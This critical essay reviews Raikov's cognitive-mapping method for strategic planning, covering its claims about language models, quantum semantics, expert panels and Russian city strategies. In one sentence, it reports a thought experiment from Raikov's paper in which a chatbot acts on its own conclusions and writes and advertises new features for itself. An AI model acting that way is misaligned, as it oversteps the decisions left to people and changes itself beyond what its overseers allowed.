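Philosophers disagree about whether a model understands any of this. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) counts 16 logically possible positions, of which scholars have defended five. The positions differ partly over whether models have inferential semantics, which concerns how statements follow from one another, or referential semantics, which links words to things. Raikov assigns machines denotative semantics, which is close to the referential kind. This complicates his division of labor, because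 it is easier to argue that a system trained on text has inferential semantics than that it has referential semantics.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether the models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures comparable to human understanding. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) goes further and argues that language models have genuine semantic intelligence without any conscious experience. It draws on quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgment. Raikov hopes that similar mathematics will supply what digital AI lacks, whereas this paper uses it to argue that human and machine meaning are alike.

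A planner could ask what the models do well without settling that dispute. *Mean Articulation Machines* describes them as very good at putting into words the "center of gravity" of a field of discussion, and argues that in many ways they can do strategy. Raikov distinguishes usual goals, which software can extrapolate from past data, from unusual ones, which it can't. Together these suggest that models may tend toward the typical answer. If they do, a city that wants an unusual future should start with its own ideas. This is a better reason for involving people than human feelings are, though it weakens as models become better at original work.

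Raikov and colleagues expect language models to raise the 33% accuracy of automatic map-building "crucially". To support this, they report an experiment in which they asked several models about photonic computing and the synthesis of its materials. The answers don't show how well a model can draw a map of a city's economy, though they may have been useful to Raikov, who now works on photonic AI. The paper's diagrams with a chatbot as the modeler come from a thought experiment. In it, the chatbot goes well beyond suggesting a decision to a leader and acts on its own conclusions by writing new features for itself and advertising them.

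The Ukrainian project is more specific about what a language model does. In Tsyganok and colleagues' method, a "knowledge engineer" runs the process and may ask a model for a list of sub-goals, to learn about the subject and check for gaps. Each expert then writes a separate list. The model groups entries that mean the same thing, under the engineer's control. It often does this badly unless the engineer tells it how many groups to make. The experts choose the best wording in each group, or "None" if they think the sub-goal doesn't matter.

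Tsyganok and colleagues keep the experts for two practical reasons. Models have no access to knowledge that nobody has written down, and they tend to rank a concept as important because it occurs often. Both reasons are easier to test than Raikov's. One could compare a model's ranking of sub-goals with the experts' ranking, and then with what happened. The paper reports no such test, and it dates from the time of GPT-3.5, so the researchers' low opinion of the models' judgment may no longer hold. They did test their genetic algorithm, which divides money among projects, and found that its results agree with an exhaustive search on small examples.

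Raikov may not expect the human role to last in its present form. Raikov and colleagues suggest that photonic computers, which process continuous light signals, could come closer to covering "the real effects of human feelings and thinking". If they did, his argument for giving people a special role would no longer hold. A city could still keep people in charge because they have to live with the result, so the goals are theirs to choose.

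### Quantum semantics

Raikov's other route to cognitive semantics is quantum semantics, which treats words somewhat like quantum particles. Only a small part of it is a calculation. Raikov describes one from an earlier paper of his, in which an ordinary computer counts how often words occur in a set of documents and applies a Hadamard operator to the counts. In quantum computing, this operator can put a quantum bit into an equal combination of 0 and 1. For two numbers, it works like this:

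(x, y) → ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2)

Suppose that "school" occurs eight times in a city's documents and "trust" never does. The operator turns (8, 0) into about (5.7, 5.7), so the missing word now has a positive value. This may be what Raikov means when he writes that the operator makes the coverage of the documents more complete. But if "trust" comes first in the list, (0, 8) becomes about (5.7, −5.7), and it is unclear what a negative word count would mean. Applying the operator twice restores the original counts, so the operator adds no information. It can't reveal that residents distrust the administration if the documents contain no sign of it.

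The rest is analogy. Raikov compares sudden insight to the way a quantum particle changes state in jumps. He also compares the way a word's meaning depends on its context to the way a quantum particle behaves as a particle or a wave. In his 2010 paper, he suggested that every word has invisible "shadow" words behind it, and illustrated the quantum bit with a coin spinning in the air. These comparisons might inspire a useful method, but they aren't evidence for one. In a 2020 paper, he concedes that the wider mathematical program needs lengthy verification, yet he also asserts, without a test, that quantum semantics makes forecasts more reliable.

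### Misplaced trust and lost skills

Raikov and Pirani worry that people will trust AI's results when they shouldn't, and that human analytical abilities will decline. They see these as greater ethical concerns than a superintelligence or "killer drones". They offer no evidence that keeping people in the process prevents misplaced trust or the decline in ability.

A leader who has a few minutes to check a drafted map will probably accept most of it. Better software could make this worse, because readers stay alert when a draft is full of mistakes but are tempted to approve it quickly when drafts are nearly always right. Raikov's order of work gives some protection, since participants name a few factors before the software drafts the map. The Ukrainian method gives more, because each expert writes a full list. Neither would preserve the skill of drawing a whole map unaided, so a group would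 have to practice that from time to time.

A center could measure the problem cheaply by adding a few false arrows to drafts during training exercises and counting how many the leaders catch. It could then repeat the exercise after a year of regular use.

### Expertocracy

If people must supply what machines can't, the choice of people matters. In 2010 Raikov argued for "expertocracy", a larger role for networks of experts in government decisions. He expected it to increase citizens' participation, their trust in the authorities and social stability. He also saw it as a benefit that expert and professional communities could legitimately lobby for their own interests.

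Open lobbying is probably better than hidden lobbying, but it makes the choice of experts more important. Raikov advises a team with a problem to bring in "the needed experts" and doesn't say who decides which ones are needed. In practice the leader who wants the plan would often decide, and could pick people likely to agree. Drawing on European experience of lobbying, Raikov says that personal trust prevails and experts work by consensus at the highest levels of government, while voting and coalitions are more common lower down. So the most important decisions would involve the smallest and most familiar circle. The Ukrainian method has a similar weakness, since the knowledge engineer forms the expert group and decides when its members agree well enough to stop.

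The 2010 paper also has no rule for who is responsible for a bad result. Raikov wants experts to contribute knowledge that can't be formalized, which makes responsibility harder to assign, because experts can't fully explain advice based on intuition and others can't easily check it. Consensus also leaves no record of who supported what. A center could publish each expert's name, employer and estimated weights alongside the plan, and require a named official to sign the plan. The experts might then speak less frankly, and the meeting would lose some of the unspoken knowledge that Raikov wants from them.

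## The Russian case studies and what they show

Raikov's public clients work under a law that regulates planning at every level of government. Russia adopted it in June 2014, and it covers goal-setting, forecasting, planning and programming, according to the entry *Federal Law No. 172-FZ “On strategic planning”* in FAOLEX, a United Nations database of legislation. Raikov counted 57,000 strategic planning documents in 2018, and the country also had 23,000 territorial planning schemes.

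These documents don't always fit together. *Determining strategic planning improvement directions in the Russian Federation's regions* (Orlov, 2025) calls for synchronizing them and giving them a single nomenclature, preferably through federal law. Raikov's method addresses a different part of the problem by helping one group agree on one plan sooner, which could even make the number of documents grow faster.

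### Fryazino and Korolev

Raikov used the method to develop strategies for Fryazino and Korolev, two "science cities" in the Moscow Region. A science city has an economy built around research and high-tech industry, and its share of researchers must exceed a legal threshold. It must also coordinate its strategy with regional and federal authorities.

According to Raikov, a city strategy used to take five to nine months, and the administration needed special planning and IT departments. He thought a city might now have only one or two months, with two or three consultants to help. He says developing a strategy through group discussion takes two to three months, which is two to seven months faster than the old practice but longer than the deadline he described allows.

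The planned participants were the city administration, managers of local enterprises, groups of experts, and residents. They were to follow the usual order of a strategic conversation, with some added steps. They would rank the goals with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. They would also check the cognitive map against data, decide how to pay for the plan, and write it up. Each city ended up with a 50-page main document and a road map of about 50 action points, covering subjects from health care and housing to the "smart city".

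Raikov expected residents to be the hardest group to include. Officials and experts may obey strict rules, he wrote, but social networks could bring chaos. So he designed two shared templates, which he calls "fractal" because groups at every level repeat the same pattern. The first is a process in which a group starts with a problem, drafts a plan, searches freely for ideas, puts them in order and produces something it can test. The second is a form with the same headings for everyone, such as goals, external factors and internal factors.

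Suppose parents want a new school and an electronics firm can't recruit engineers. Normally, the parents might send the city a petition and the firm might send an investment forecast. If both fill in the form instead, both may list the shortage of family housing as an internal weakness, and the moderator can put it on the map as a single item.

This is a sensible idea, but residents may not have used the templates in either city. Raikov presents them as additions to an approach he had applied only with the authorities' team and expert groups. He doesn't report how many residents took part or which action points came from them. A common form also doesn't settle whose goals should take priority when the parents and the firm want the same land.

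Fryazino's mayor presented a strategy in 2016 that is probably the one Raikov worked on, although the mayor's slides don't name him. Sergeev (2016), in *Стратегия социально-экономического развития Наукограда Фрязино до 2025 года* ("Strategy for the socio-economic development of the science city of Fryazino to 2025"), set targets that someone could check:

| Target | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| City budget revenue, billion rubles | 1.82 | 2.44 |
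| New or modernized high-productivity jobs, running total | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Annual output shipped, billion rubles | 70 | 125 |
| Population | 62,000 | 65,500 |
| Residents fully satisfied with online city services | 70% | 80% |

The jobs target looks fragile. Sergeev expected companies in the city's special economic zone to create 4,340 jobs by 2025. Istok, a maker of microwave electronics, would provide 88% of the zone's investment but only 11% of its jobs. About 60% of the jobs would come from firms listed only as "other", which would provide less than 5% of the investment. A good discussion of causes should have led someone to ask who these firms were and why they would come.

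The slides also list an analog optical processor among the city's possible breakthrough projects. This may reflect Raikov's influence, since he has a research interest in optical computing, but the city has many electronics firms, and people there could easily have proposed it without him.

The target year has passed, and the data to judge the strategy probably exist. A 2016 government decree requires monitoring of science cities' action plans, and a letter from the Russian Academy of Sciences shows it was still reviewing material under the decree in 2025. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of Fryazino's results with its targets, and Raikov gives no later results for either city.

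Even good results would be hard to credit to the strategy. If the ruble targets are in current prices, inflation alone moves the city toward them. Demand for microwave electronics, which armies use in radar, may also have risen after 2022 because of the war. A fairer check would be to count how many of the 50 or so action points the city carried out and ask which of those it would have done anyway.

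### The Moscow tourism plan

Raikov's other detailed case is a tourism strategy for a city he calls only "the megapolis". The city was almost certainly Moscow. A seminar notice from the Institute of Control Sciences announces a talk by Raikov on Moscow's draft tourism strategy, which covers the period to 2025 and uses the same methods.

He credits Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with practical implementation and financial support, alongside a state research grant, so BCG was probably his direct client, and the city government was presumably the final customer. BCG was studying the subject at about that time. *Tourists Avoid Moscow Due to Perceived High Costs, Lack of Safety* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that BCG had polled 3,500 tourists about why they didn't go to Moscow.

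The meeting to build the map took four hours, according to Raikov, with 35 brainstorming sessions running at once. The participants first made a goal tree. They then used a SWOT analysis to list about 70 factors that could affect tourism, condensed these to 15, and estimated how strongly the 15 affected one another. After a check against data, the software solved the forward and inverse problems and found an "optimal scenario".

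Condensing the list cut the number of possible arrows from 4,830 to 210, and most of those are never drawn. The typical map in Raikov's slides, *Strategic analysis of the long-term future needs of educational services*, has about 15 factors and 60 connections. If the Moscow group also had about 60 connections and spent an hour on them, it had about one minute for each.

Merging factors can also hide important distinctions. BCG put tourists' answers about high costs and lack of safety under "biases", separately from structural barriers. A map with a single "safety" factor couldn't show whether a city needs more police or better publicity. Raikov doesn't list the 70 factors or explain how the group chose which ones to merge.

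"Optimal" is also too strong a word for what the procedure produces. In *Автоматизированный синтез когнитивной модели на основе анализа больших данных и глубокого обучения* ("Automated synthesis of a cognitive model based on big data analysis and deep learning"), Raikov (2018) explains that the genetic algorithm finds several adequate solutions, and the team's leader then picks one based on what he or she knows and wants. The "optimal" scenario may therefore simply be the one the leader prefers.

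Raikov found that a small change in how the city allocated its resources, or a few mistakes, could turn the optimistic scenario into a pessimistic one. This sensitivity might be a real feature of Moscow's tourism, or it might come from the map. In a linear map without loops, cutting every action by 5% cuts the total gain by 5%, which would probably not turn success into failure. A reversal would require something else, such as a strong feedback loop or a cutoff between "optimistic" and "pessimistic" that is close to the forecast. Raikov doesn't report testing this by rerunning the model with slightly different weights.

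Raikov reports that the work helped find events with multiplying effects and rank the city's priorities, but he doesn't say whether Moscow followed the advice. Visitor numbers would be a poor measure of the advice's quality, because the pandemic and then the war upset forecasts for the years to 2025.

### What the 93% measures

The data check used in this work was developed from an experiment on sorting documents. The 93% accuracy for identifying factors comes from the same experiment, but the 2018 paper shows that this result is narrower than it sounds.

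Experts had already drawn a map of 19 factors in Moscow tourism, such as growth in the number of tourists and in the length of their stay. Raikov took 16,227 news texts from an online service that groups them by subject, and matched sets of texts to factors. He trained a neural network to recognize which factor a text belonged to. He compared samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,868 documents, using 70% of each for training and 30% for testing. With the largest sample, the network assigned 93% of test documents to the correct one of three factors.

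If the largest sample was split this way, the test set had about 1,460 documents, and the network misfiled about 100 of them. But 4,868 is almost exactly 30% of 16,227, so it may be the number of test documents for the whole collection, in which case the network was trained on more than 11,000 texts.

The paper's text omits details needed to judge how hard the task was. With three equally common categories, random guessing would be right a third of the time. If 80% of the documents belonged to one category, a program that always chose it would score 80%. The similarity of the categories also matters, since telling travel news from financial news is much easier than telling "more tourists" from "longer stays".

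People supplied the factors, and the network didn't discover any that the experts had missed. The 93% figure doesn't cover the arrows, their weights or the quality of the resulting advice. A planner needs to know, for example, whether a 10% rise in hotel prices would keep visitors away, and a large number of articles about hotel prices doesn't show that. So the experiment supports using software to file documents under a map's factors, and perhaps to warn a group when a factor has no documents behind it. Raikov concludes that the result justifies drafting new maps automatically, but that goes much further than the test.

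### Other government projects

Raikov lists many other uses, including the development of Russia's information technology market and regional work on education, health care, social security, housing and utilities, property management and youth policy. He adds that the results helped develop several government situational centers. He doesn't name the regions or describe what any of them did differently afterwards.

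Some of the work has a public record. Ermakov and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on television ratings and a 2014 article on a cloud service for railway accidents. Raikov also co-wrote a 2019 article on what digital technology different industries need. The mayor's slides document the Fryazino project, and the seminar notice and Raikov's own papers document the Moscow plan. Raikov offers little about the regional projects beyond the list.

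Ermakov and colleagues also show a map for what looks like a land development project. Its 15 short labels include "lake", "investor", "roads", "reputation" and "success". The people who made the map probably knew what they meant by "success", but an outsider couldn't tell whether it meant profit, visitors or satisfied residents, and so couldn't check whether the project achieved it.

### How much time the method saves

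Raikov reports that his conditions make strategic meetings four to five times shorter. He also reports that meetings went from four days to one day, or even to four hours. Assuming eight-hour days, these are fourfold and eightfold reductions, so his figures agree only roughly.

If they are right, cutting a meeting of 35 managers from four days to four hours reduces the time it takes from 1,120 working hours to 140. But the Moscow case shows that a meeting's length can understate the work involved. If each of the 35 simultaneous brainstorming sessions had five people in it, the four hours took 700 hours of work, not counting preparation and writing the plan.

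The comparison is also hard to interpret. Raikov doesn't give the number of meetings, their subjects, or how he chose the ones that didn't meet his conditions. He refers to 35 years of experience, so some of the slower meetings may date from the 1980s, when groups worked without modern computers. An organization that hires a consultant and clears its managers' calendars may also be more ready to agree than one that doesn't. And a firm moderator with a good agenda might save most of that time without any map. One could test this by giving similar groups the same moderator and agenda, and letting only half of them use the map and the genetic algorithm.

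None of these accounts includes an outside evaluator. Raikov's co-authors are often his colleagues. Ermakov, Merkulov and Panfilov, for example, all worked at New Strategies, the agency he directed. Raikov has received a Russian government prize for science and technology, but official recognition doesn't replace measurements.

A group can also agree quickly on a bad plan. Raikov acknowledged part of this risk in 2018, when he wrote that a map built in two or three hours may leave out important factors and links because participants lack information, have to hurry or are biased. He also considers a map inseparable from the people who built it. This may help them commit to the plan, but it makes the map harder for anyone else to check.

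The best case for the method holds even if the map's forecasts are wrong. The procedure makes officials say what they want before they list projects, and give their reasons. One official may think that more tourists will help local shops, while another thinks they will drive residents away. In an ordinary meeting, both could vote for "developing tourism" without noticing that they disagree. On a map, they have to decide whether the arrow is positive or negative. If the decisions are no worse than before, saving several days of senior managers' time is a good reason to use the procedure. The case studies make this plausible, but they don't compare decisions made with and without the procedure.

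### Transport emergencies

Raikov wants to apply the same approach to train crashes and other transport accidents, where the first hour is critical for saving the injured. He had published on railway accidents by 2014, but in 2020 he wrote that quick agreement between people at the scene, officials and remote experts was still a "subject for further implementation in practice". Using the approach in emergency response is therefore a proposal, although elsewhere in the same paper he writes as if it had already sped up emergency meetings.

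The existing procedure takes four hours, which is fast enough for a tourism strategy but, as Raikov accepts, far too slow for rescuing people trapped in a train. He suggests that software could draft the map and cut the process to "only some minutes", and cites the 93% result as encouraging. But that test used news articles about a subject the experts had already mapped. After a crash, the software would have to map a new situation from a few incomplete and possibly false reports.

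Raikov cites research that traces accidents to messages that are never sent, or are inappropriate, incomplete or misunderstood. A shared map might reduce misunderstandings, but it would help less when a message is missing, such as a warning that a derailed tank car contains chlorine. Time spent on the map could also delay the call that reveals the chlorine. Rescue services could test the method by running the same simulated crash with and without it, then comparing how soon help reached the injured and how many orders the teams had to reverse.
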